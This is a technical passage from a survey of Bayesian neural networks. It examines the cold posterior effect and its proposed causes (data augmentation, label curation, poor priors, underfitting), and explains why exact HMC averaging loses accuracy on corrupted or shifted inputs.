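$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\exp\!\big(-U(w)/T\big)=\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights. As $T$ approaches zero, only the MAP solution remains. A temperature above 1 gives a warm, flatter posterior. Temperature scaling is a different operation that does not change the distribution over weights.

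At $T=0.1$ the formula treats each training example as if it had occurred ten times. It also raises the prior to the tenth power, which for a Gaussian prior means dividing the variance by ten. One can instead cool the likelihood alone and leave the prior as it was:

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

If a single weight has prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and one measurement of it, with noise variance 1, equals 2, the ordinary posterior is $\mathcal N(1,\,0.5)$. Cooling the whole posterior to $T=0.1$ gives $\mathcal N(1,\,0.05)$, which has the same mean and a tenth of the variance. Cooling only the likelihood to the same temperature gives $\mathcal N(1.82,\,0.09)$, so the mean also moves towards the measurement.

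With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior with a prior variance of $\sigma^2$ is the same as cooling only the likelihood with a prior variance of $T\sigma^2$. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that an experimenter who searches over enough prior variances will therefore find the same models either way.

In variational inference, cooling the likelihood amounts to multiplying the KL term of the evidence lower bound by $T$. Several groups did this before 2020 because it improved results, and Wenzel and colleagues list KL weights as low as 0.00001. They also found cooled posteriors in earlier work on stochastic-gradient MCMC, including one case where a coding mistake caused the cooling. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

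### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues used a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM text classifier on the IMDB film reviews, the two architectures that Izmailov and colleagues later adapted for HMC. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The image network had batch normalisation and was trained with random flips and shifted crops of the images.

Their sampler was a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC with momentum. Without its refinements, one step is

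$$m\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)\,m-h\,\nabla\hat U(w)+\sqrt{2\gamma hT}\;\xi,\qquad w\leftarrow w+h\,m,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a friction constant, $\nabla\hat U$ is the energy gradient estimated from a small batch, and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The temperature affects only the size of the noise. At $T=0$ the noise disappears and the step is ordinary gradient descent with momentum, so a very cold sampler is close to conventional training.

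The CIFAR-10 ensemble averaged 27 networks from a run of 1,500 epochs. At $T=1$ it classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one conventionally trained network. Below $T=0.1$ both accuracy and cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct label) were clearly better than at $T=1$. The improvement lasted down to $T=0.0001$, where the ensemble also outperformed the conventional network. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

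On both tasks, cooling also improved two measures of uncertainty, the expected calibration error and the Brier score (the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer). So cooling did not simply raise accuracy while making the predictions overconfident.

Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior is poor. They recommended finding out why cold posteriors work before trying to approximate the posterior more closely.

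### How accurate was the sampling?

Bad predictions at $T=1$ could come from bad samples, so Wenzel and colleagues borrowed two checks from molecular simulation. The first is the kinetic temperature, which for a group of $d$ weights is $\lVert m\rVert^2/d$, apart from a rescaling. In an accurate simulation at $T=1$, it averages 1 and 99% of its values fall inside a known interval. The second is the configurational temperature, $w\cdot\nabla U(w)/d$, which should also average 1. They ran the CIFAR-10 sampler with and without two refinements, a preconditioner that gives each layer its own scale and a step size that shrinks to zero in repeated cycles.

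| Refinements at $T=1$ | Kinetic temperatures inside the 99% interval | Configurational temperature | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| Cyclical steps only | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| Preconditioner only | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% | 0.381 |
| Neither | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% | 0.507 |

More accurate simulation improved predictions at $T=1$, most visibly in cross-entropy. On IMDB, it raised accuracy from chance level to 82%. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped improving at about 88%, below what cooling achieved.

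They also tested the sampler on artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, for which $T=1$ must be best on average. HMC on small networks and stochastic-gradient MCMC both performed best at $T=1$, so omitting the Metropolis test did not create a spurious effect there. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 remained best with batches of 32 to 256 images. Extrapolating from their ensembles, they estimated that even an infinitely large one would reach a cross-entropy of 0.341 at $T=1$, still worse than a cold ensemble.

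However, the two temperature checks are local, so a chain that never leaves one region of weight space can pass both even if most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. Noci and colleagues, who used the same checks, acknowledge that their sampling may be inaccurate even when the checks are satisfied. Batch noise and finite step sizes also raise the sampler's effective temperature, so Izmailov and colleagues expect a sampler set to $T=1$ to spread out too widely. If it does, a lower setting would partly correct the error.

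The IMDB result has also proved fragile. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$ and a cross-entropy of 0.35, compared with the 81% and 0.45 they read from the 2020 paper. They did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10.

### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues analyse why augmentation gives no valid likelihood by treating the random alteration of an image as a hidden variable $z$. A proper likelihood would average the probability of the label over alterations, $\mathbb E_z[p(y\mid x,z,w)]$, whereas the usual training loss averages the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one crop of an image and 0.1 on another. The proper likelihood is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.3. The wrong label also gets 0.3, so the two values add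 up to 0.6 rather than 1 and are not label probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how much data an augmented training set contains. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that augmentation should not change the number of examples. Izmailov and colleagues reply that it gives the network more data, so a sharper posterior is reasonable. Noci and colleagues agree but note that altered copies of an image are not independent, so they must add less data than the same number of independent images would.

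Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation with the sampler and code from 2020. They switched augmentation on and off, and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation.

| CIFAR-10 set-up | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | Cross-entropy, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
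| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved results when the network was trained with data augmentation and worsened them when it was not, whichever normalisation the network used. This is the strongest evidence about the cause of the cold posterior effect. Developers may keep using cold posteriors because the best result in the table combines augmentation with cooling.

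Wenzel and colleagues called an earlier run, without data augmentation or batch normalisation, slightly inconclusive. Accuracy was 87.8% at a temperature of about 0.02 and 87.1% at $T=1$, while cross-entropy was practically the same at both. Izmailov and colleagues cite the run as evidence that $T=1$ is near-optimal.

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to test six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews, without data augmentation. $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They ran only one chain of 40 samples at each temperature, so small differences may be noise. But the result agrees with those from the long chains, which all used $T=1$ and outperformed deep ensembles on ordinary test data.

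Noci and colleagues confirmed that augmentation produced the effect on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and that $T=1$ was close to optimal without it. But they also found the effect without augmentation in other circumstances. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the architecture and that turning augmentation off does not remove it for every model.

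### Curated labels and overstated noise

Benchmark datasets contain few ambiguous images. The people who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to reject a picture if two objects in it were about equally prominent. In a theory from 2020 that Noci and colleagues describe, Aitchison argues that a model should take such filtering into account. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently and it enters the dataset only if all of them agree. If each chooses label $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,w)$, the chance that they all choose it is

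$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

which is a likelihood cooled to $T=1/S$. With two labellers and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they agree on the likelier label with probability 0.64 and on the other with probability 0.04. In the remaining 32% of cases they disagree and discard the image.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN both went through some curation, so the theory predicts an effect on both even without augmentation, but Noci and colleagues found none. They then simulated stronger curation by training a network on part of the data, using copies of it to label the rest, and keeping only the images on which all the copies agreed. A cold posterior effect appeared when they filtered both the training and test sets, but not when they filtered the training set alone.

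That difference matters for failure detection because a filtered test set lacks the ambiguous images on which cautious predictions do better, so sharper predictions score well on it. Radiologists can't discard the scans on which they disagree, so a benefit of cooling that depends on a filtered test set may not carry over to their work.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors greatly overstate how random the labels are, especially for carefully labelled datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that readers test their own beliefs by asking how much they would learn if the training images were labelled again. Most people would expect to learn very little, and a cold posterior may reflect that belief better than the standard posterior does.

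Their clearest case is Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for predicting numbers whose posterior has an exact formula. Cooling this posterior to temperature $T$ is equivalent to multiplying both the prior variance and the noise variance by $T$. If an experimenter has set both variances four times too high, $T=0.25$ gives exactly the posterior that the correct values would have given. Cooling can therefore help even when inference is exact, because it can compensate for errors in the model.

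Classification is less simple. Raising label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the power 2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which don't add up to 1, and Adlam and colleagues say that there is no direct equivalence between cooling and changing the prior. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that tempered posteriors are nonetheless valid Bayesian posteriors if one changes the likelihood and the prior together. The algebra is short. Define a sharpened likelihood $q$ and its normalising factor $Z$:

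$$q(y\mid x,w)=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}}{Z(x,w)},\qquad Z(x,w)=\sum_c p(c\mid x,w)^{1/T}.$$

The cooled likelihood then separates into two products:

$$\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}=\prod_i q(y_i\mid x_i,w)\;\times\;\prod_i Z(x_i,w).$$

The second product doesn't depend on the labels, so we can treat it as part of the prior. With two classes and $T=0.5$, $Z$ is 1 for a network that is certain about an input and 0.5 for one that gives both classes equal probability. A network that is certain about ten training images therefore gets 1,024 times the prior weight of one that gives both classes equal probability on all ten. In effect, cooling adds the assumption that the training images are unambiguous.

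This reinterpretation does not automatically bring back the guarantee for error ranking, because the exact Bayesian prediction under the changed model would average the sharpened probabilities $q$, while the cold posterior experiments above average the original $p$.

### An unsuitable prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from this prior and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through the resulting networks, a typical network favoured the same few classes for every image. That is an unreasonable prior belief about photographs. But the effect appeared at every prior variance they tried. In a separate experiment with simple fully connected networks, deeper or wider networks had a lower best temperature. This also points to the prior, since a larger network has more weights that the data do not determine.

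Varying the size of the training set is a more direct test. The log-likelihood is a sum over $n$ examples while the log-prior appears only once, so the prior has more influence on the posterior when $n$ is small. If a poor prior causes the cold posterior effect, cooling should help more on small datasets. The curation explanation implies no such change, because a random subset of curated images is just as curated as the whole.

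Noci and colleagues ran the sampler on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of updates for each size. The full dataset had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was stronger in smaller subsets. They found the same pattern with points from two overlapping clusters, where the best classifier is a straight line, which a small network can represent. With 32 training points, the boundary between the classes was simpler at $T=0.01$ than at $T=1$. They interpret this to mean that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions.

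They also report that Fortuin and colleagues tested other priors. In fully connected networks, priors with heavier tails improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved performance less, while priors with correlated weights improved performance without reducing the effect. A prior that improves performance therefore doesn't always reduce the effect.

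Izmailov and colleagues defend the Gaussian prior. On both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, short HMC runs at $T=1$ were more accurate than conventional training at every prior variance they tested. Accuracy on IMDB was 86.6% with the Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians. These results are compatible with those of Noci and colleagues, because a prior can be harmless with 40,960 training images and harmful with 4,096. Medical classifiers often have small training sets, so the results on subsets may be more relevant to them than those on the full benchmark.

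*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) adds a case in which the prior determines whether cooling or warming helps. The experiment compared four prior widths in a Bayesian generative adversarial network, which learns to generate data instead of classifying it. The best posterior was cold with a narrow prior and warm with a wide one. The target distribution had a single peak, so the experiment only demonstrates the mechanism.

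Another proposed explanation was that conventional training inherits a useful bias from its starting weights, which posterior sampling destroys. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by training a network conventionally, sampling for 500 epochs, and then returning to conventional training. The network recovered its original accuracy and cross-entropy, so sampling had not destroyed anything that further training needed.

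### Underfitting

Zhang connects these explanations through underfitting, which occurs when a model fails to capture patterns that its training data support. He proves that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Part of the reason is visible when one cools only the likelihood. With $\lambda=1/T$, the average fit to the training data changes at the rate

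$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_\lambda\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]\ge 0.$$

A variance can't be negative, so cooling never worsens the average fit to the training data. If cooling also improves predictions on new data, the posterior at $T=1$ fit the training data too loosely.

The effect requires underfitting, which can have several causes, including a prior that restricts the weights or a likelihood that treats clean labels as noisy. This requirement also explains why statisticians concerned about misspecification usually recommend warming the posterior. Their examples involve models that become too confident in a bad fit, whereas the networks in these experiments underfit the data.

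Noci and colleagues produced the effect separately with artificial curation, with data augmentation and with small subsets of the data, and they attribute the effect in small subsets to the prior. They therefore doubt that cold posteriors in practice have a single cause or remedy. In 2023, Arbel and colleagues still considered the effect not fully explained. They also mention the argument that some of the tightest theoretical bounds on a classifier's error rate contain a temperature. The ordinary evidence lower bound has no temperature, and it measures closeness to the posterior without directly limiting the error rate. A developer who wants few mistakes would then have a reason to tune the temperature whatever the prior.

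These explanations cast doubt on the second premise of the guarantee, that the prior and likelihood fit the world. With data augmentation, the distribution at $T=1$ doesn't come from a proper likelihood, so its poor predictions are not evidence against exact inference. The subset experiments are more of a problem for it, because they used a proper likelihood and the ordinary posterior still performed worse than a cooled one.

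### Cooling an approximation

Cooling can bring the predictions of an approximate inference method closer to those of exact inference. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) demonstrates this for Gaussian posteriors. Mean-field inference can make predictions vary too much on inputs like the training data, even though it makes each weight's distribution too narrow.

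In a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with prior variance 1 for each weight, 99 measurements at the input (1, 1) with noise variance 1 determine the sum of the weights precisely but provide no information about their difference. In the exact posterior, the weights are almost perfectly anticorrelated, so their errors cancel at (1, 1). The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, each with variance 0.01, so their errors no longer cancel.

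| Predictive variance at | (1, 1), as in training | (1, −1), unlike training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| Mean-field, $T=1$ | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mean-field, $T=0.5$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mean-field, $T=100$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Cooling to about $T=0.5$ reproduces the exact variance on the familiar input but moves the variance on the unfamiliar one further from its exact value. Correcting the variance on the unfamiliar input takes a temperature of about 100. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* notes that some temperature above 1 may improve calibration on OOD inputs. A temperature tuned on ordinary test data can therefore discard the uncertainty that would have identified unfamiliar inputs. If a variational method works best at a temperature below 1, that is not evidence that the exact posterior would also need cooling.

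### Effects on error scores

Most of the gains from cooling are in accuracy and average predictive quality. Cooling can affect error ranking differently. For example, suppose a binary classifier receives two inputs, A and B. Across posterior samples at temperature $T$, the logit for the predicted class is distributed as $\mathcal N(2,\,4T)$ on A and $\mathcal N(1.5,\,0.25T)$ on B, where the samples agree more closely.

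| $T$ | Average probability, A | Average probability, B | Ranked safer | Mutual information, A | Mutual information, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | B | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | A | 0.022 | 0.0019 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.82 | A | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

On input A, cooling raises the average probability of the predicted class and nearly eliminates the disagreement between samples. This improves the log-likelihood if the predicted class is right, but it also reverses the ranking of the two inputs. Which order is better depends on whether the original spread was justified. If the prediction for A really is wrong 22% of the time, cooling has made the ranking worse. If the $T=1$ posterior was too wide because it underfitted, cooling may have corrected the ranking.

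Disagreement scores can shrink and still rank inputs equally well. Mutual information on A falls by a factor of more than 80 but remains about ten times as high as on B, so AUROC does not necessarily fall. However, a review threshold set at $T=1$ would stop working because hardly any input would exceed it.

The loss is more serious when the posterior has several separate regions. Suppose two equally wide regions contain 60% and 40% of the probability. On some input, networks from the larger region give the predicted class a probability of 0.99, and networks from the smaller region give it 0.01. The average at $T=1$ is 0.60. At $T=0.1$ the odds between the regions grow from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx58$, so the average becomes 0.97. An input with a 40% chance of error now ranks as safer than one where every network gives the predicted class 0.90. Cooling damages the total error score as well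 as the disagreement score, because it removes the networks that disagreed.

A cold posterior can rank its predictions less well than the posterior at $T=1$ and still be the better selective classifier if its accuracy is sufficiently higher. In the CIFAR-10 rerun with batch normalisation and augmentation, cooling to $T=0.1$ removed 29% of the errors. If AUROC at $T=1$ were 0.90, a value chosen only for illustration, then by the formula for AUGRC (the area under the generalised risk curve), the cold posterior would remain the better selective classifier until its AUROC fell below about 0.82.

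The main temperature experiments don't show how temperature affects failure detection. Wenzel and colleagues report accuracy, cross-entropy, the Brier score and calibration error. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling improved accuracy on corrupted images, but they measured OOD detection only at $T=1$. No published work seems to directly compare misclassification or OOD detection across posterior temperatures.

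The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian deep Q-learning, where the program estimates the value of each possible action and uses its uncertainty to help decide what to try next. It tested five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and performance was better at lower temperatures. Cooling understates uncertainty, which might harm exploration. However, a game score depends on the quality of both the value estimates and their uncertainty, so better estimates could have outweighed worse exploration.

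An experiment on error detection could separate the two by fixing one set of predicted labels and scoring them with posteriors at several temperatures. Izmailov and colleagues have already drawn HMC samples at six temperatures for one network on IMDB, which is most of what the experiment would need.

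## How exact averaging loses accuracy under covariate shift

The exact Bayesian average remains the best predictor under covariate shift if its assumptions hold. But on corrupted images, the HMC reference lost its advantage over methods that need less compute and was no more accurate than a single conventional network. The main cause seems to be weights that the training data leave undetermined. These weights don't reduce accuracy on images like the training images, but corruption can make them affect the predictions.

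### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation at five intensities. Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on clean images and tested it on 16 corruptions at all intensities. The table gives the averages and each method's closeness to HMC on the same images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

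| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Small-batch HMC | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Small-batch HMC, cyclical steps | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
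| Small-batch HMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 73.4% | 79.7% | 0.205 |

HMC and the single network are tied, since their accuracies vary between runs with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.8 points. This variation is too small to explain the gaps of six points to the ensemble and eight to SGLD. Some corruptions are much worse than the average. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that on the strongest pixelation, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly and the MAP solution 69%. On clean images, HMC was more than five points ahead.

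Izmailov and colleagues point out that the two samplers with cyclical steps agree with HMC most often but are less accurate on corrupted images than the two simpler samplers. They suggest that a more faithful approximation can be less robust. The table only weakly supports this as a general pattern. Across the seven cheaper methods, those closer to HMC in total variation tend to be slightly more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between closeness and accuracy. The correlation falls to 0.09 without the single network, which is the least accurate and the furthest from HMC, and it is −0.40 among the four samplers alone. With only seven methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods also differ in many ways besides their closeness to HMC.

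HMC's own accuracy, 70.9%, is clearer evidence. A method that matched HMC's predictions exactly would have the same accuracy, so any method that is now more accurate would lose accuracy if it matched HMC closely enough.

The reference is less reliable under covariate shift than on clean images, as the disagreement between its chains showed. But the chains had similar average accuracies, and the same loss of accuracy occurs in smaller networks, where the cause is easier to analyse.

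### Dead pixels

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits on a black background. Many pixels near the edge have the value 0 in every training image, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call them dead pixels. Let $v$ be the weight from a dead pixel to one unit in the first layer of a fully connected network, and let $u$ be all the other weights. During training the network always multiplies $v$ by zero, so $v$ can't affect any training prediction, and the likelihood depends only on $u$. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of $u$, the posterior is

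$$p(u,v\mid D)\;\propto\;\big[p(D\mid u)\,p(u)\big]\;p(v).$$

The posterior of $v$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many training images there are, so each posterior sample has a random value for $v$. MAP training instead sets $v$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Suppose noise in a test image now makes the dead pixel grey. The MAP network multiplies the pixel's value by zero, so the prediction stays the same. Each posterior sample multiplies the value by a different random number and passes the result to the next layer.

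In a model that is linear in its weights, these random contributions would cancel in the average. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and only the uncertainty grows when an input leaves the region of the training data. In a neural network, the activation function prevents the contributions from cancelling. For example, suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 from a feature that the network has learned, and dead pixels add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. (With a prior variance of 1/100, a hundred dead pixels that all take the value 3 would add this much.) The unit's average output over the posterior is

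$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1+3Z)\big]=\Phi(\tfrac13)+3\,\varphi(\tfrac13)\approx0.63+1.13=1.76,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $\Phi$ its distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Under MAP the output is 1. In 37% of the posterior samples the output is zero, so the learned feature has no effect at all, and in many others it is several times too large. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they had in training.

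### Constant directions and image patches

One could simply delete dead pixels, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. Their contribution to a unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}+\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

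The last term is always zero in training, so the difference between the two pixels behaves like a dead pixel. If the two weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, then $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$ also has a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$, and the training data don't change its distribution. MAP training makes the two weights equal.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the general case with the same change of coordinates. If every training input satisfies $\sum_i c_ix_i=c_0$, and the constants are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, then the combination

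$$\sum_i c_iw_i-c_0b,$$

where $b$ is the unit's bias, has the posterior $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$, the same as its prior. The MAP solution sets this combination to zero.

Real images seldom satisfy such equations exactly, but a direction in which they vary very little has almost the same effect. In a linear regression with a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1/100 and 50,000 examples, the data outweigh the prior only in directions where the inputs have a standard deviation above about 0.045.

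Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST by projecting the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, which are directions in input space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with the least variation, the HMC weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 components with the least variation hurt HMC but hardly affected MAP. Noise along the 50 with the most variation affected both about equally.

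Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so no weight is tied to a particular pixel, and dead pixels at the border do not necessarily cause problems. But the filter's inputs are small patches of the image, and if all the training patches satisfy a linear equation, the proof still applies. Shifting an image sideways leaves its patches unchanged, and convolutional networks sampled with HMC performed well under such shifts. They performed poorly under Gaussian noise, which breaks every linear equation at once. The problem can also occur deeper in the network, because a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training image acts as a dead pixel for the next layer.

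Small training sets leave more directions undetermined. For example, 50 MNIST images span at most 50 of the 784 input dimensions. A fully connected network trained on 50 images reached 66.4% accuracy on ordinary test images with MAP and 53.4% with HMC. With 1,000 training images, both methods reached about 90%. Medical classifiers trained on few images could therefore lose accuracy from exact averaging even without a change of scanner.

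### Tests on digits and photographs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used much smaller networks than the 2021 reference because HMC takes so much computation. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each HMC run was a single chain of 100 iterations, with the first ten discarded, and the deep ensembles had ten members. The table shows results for the fully connected network on MNIST.

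| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

All three methods are almost equally accurate on clean digits. HMC is 27 points less accurate than MAP under Gaussian noise and 28 points less under the brightness corruption, but only a few points less under motion blur. A shortage of posterior samples can't explain these gaps, since using 1,200 samples instead of 100 raised accuracy under the brightness corruption only from 22.3% to 23.4%.

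With the convolutional network on MNIST, the ensemble was consistently more accurate than HMC on corrupted digits. Under the brightness and fog corruptions, HMC with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC was most competitive when the corruption rotated, sheared, scaled or shifted the digit.

On CIFAR-10, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on clean photographs but less accurate than even a single MAP network on most corruptions at the second-highest intensity. Noise again reduced its accuracy the most. The larger network in the 2021 reference showed the same pattern, so the pattern probably does not depend on the small architecture.

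When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on the photographed house numbers of SVHN, HMC was almost 20 points behind both MAP and the ensemble in accuracy, but with fully connected networks all the methods did about equally well. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on STL-10, a separate set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, HMC did better than MAP but clearly worse than the ensemble.

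HMC can still beat MAP under covariate shift, as it did on a version of MNIST in which ten extra pixels reveal the correct label in training but not in the test. With the fully connected network, HMC reached 90.8% accuracy and MAP 88.7%. With the convolutional network, HMC reached 64.3% and MAP 48.6%, but the ensemble did better than both, at 73.0%. The extra pixels vary during training, so the data constrain the weights attached to them, and the dead-pixel problem does not arise.

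### Why cheaper methods are more robust

A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions. Each has weights close to zero in the undetermined directions, so the average is as insensitive to those directions as a single network. These weights are close to zero because training ordinarily uses weight decay and small starting weights. Without weight decay, an undetermined weight keeps its starting value because the gradient never moves it. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained without weight decay and varied the size of the starting weights, smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions.

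Mean-field variational inference is more robust because it can't represent correlated weights. When two pixels are always equally bright, the data determine only $w_1+w_2$. As in the earlier linear model with two weights, the approximation then also makes $w_1-w_2$ precise, which removes the uncertainty that reduces accuracy under shift. For a dead pixel, the uncertainty doesn't depend on correlations between weights, so mean-field inference reproduces the prior just as the exact posterior does. This partial protection may explain why mean-field inference falls between MAP and HMC under Gaussian noise.

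A Gaussian approximation with correlated weights would be closer to the posterior than the mean-field one. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that it would match the prior in every direction the training data leave undetermined, and so would have the same weakness as exact inference. With the standard prior, a better approximation can therefore cause worse predictions on noisy images. Izmailov and colleagues had already suggested, in their study of the reference posterior, that the success of approximate Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of poor approximation.

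This account doesn't obviously explain why SGLD was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C. In a long enough run, SGLD's noise should also spread the weights that the data don't determine to the width of the prior. The runs may have been too short for that, or SGLD's samples may differ from HMC's in some other way. Comparing the spread of SGLD's first-layer weights with that of the prior would help distinguish these explanations.

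### What cooling changes

Cooling the whole posterior also sharpens the prior, so the variance in an undetermined direction falls from $\alpha^2$ to $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the noise in the ReLU example has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3, and the unit's average output is 1.00, the same as under MAP. Cooling only the likelihood would not help, because it leaves the prior unchanged.

Izmailov and colleagues observed this effect on MNIST with a fully connected network. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the test images, a conventional network was almost 60% accurate, while a single HMC sample at $T=1$ was only about 20% accurate. Neither averaging the samples nor changing the width of the prior closed the gap. At $T=0.001$, HMC was about as accurate as the conventional network.

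Cooling the posterior does not solve the wider problem of HMC losing accuracy under covariate shift. On MNIST, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cooling helped with some kinds of noise but made HMC worse on the brightness and stripe corruptions, with no significant improvement on average. On CIFAR-10, it helped with noise but improved performance only marginally across all corruptions, and it significantly reduced performance on clean images. However, the CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, because the prior variance also differed, at 1/3 for the cold posterior and 1/100 for the ordinary one.

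### A prior that follows the inputs

A more direct remedy is to give the undetermined weights a narrow prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It applies to the weights $w^{(1)}$ of each first-layer unit:

$$p(w^{(1)})=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a principal component with variance $s^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha s^2+\epsilon$, so where the inputs never vary, only the tiny $\epsilon$ remains. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior makes no use of the training labels.

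The EmpCov prior improved HMC's accuracy under most shifts for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional one on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains under noise corruptions. HMC became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on SVHN and STL-10. HMC with EmpCov was also the only version of HMC that consistently matched the ensembles in log-likelihood and calibration on CIFAR-10-C. Even with EmpCov, HMC did worse than MAP on the contrast corruption of CIFAR-10.

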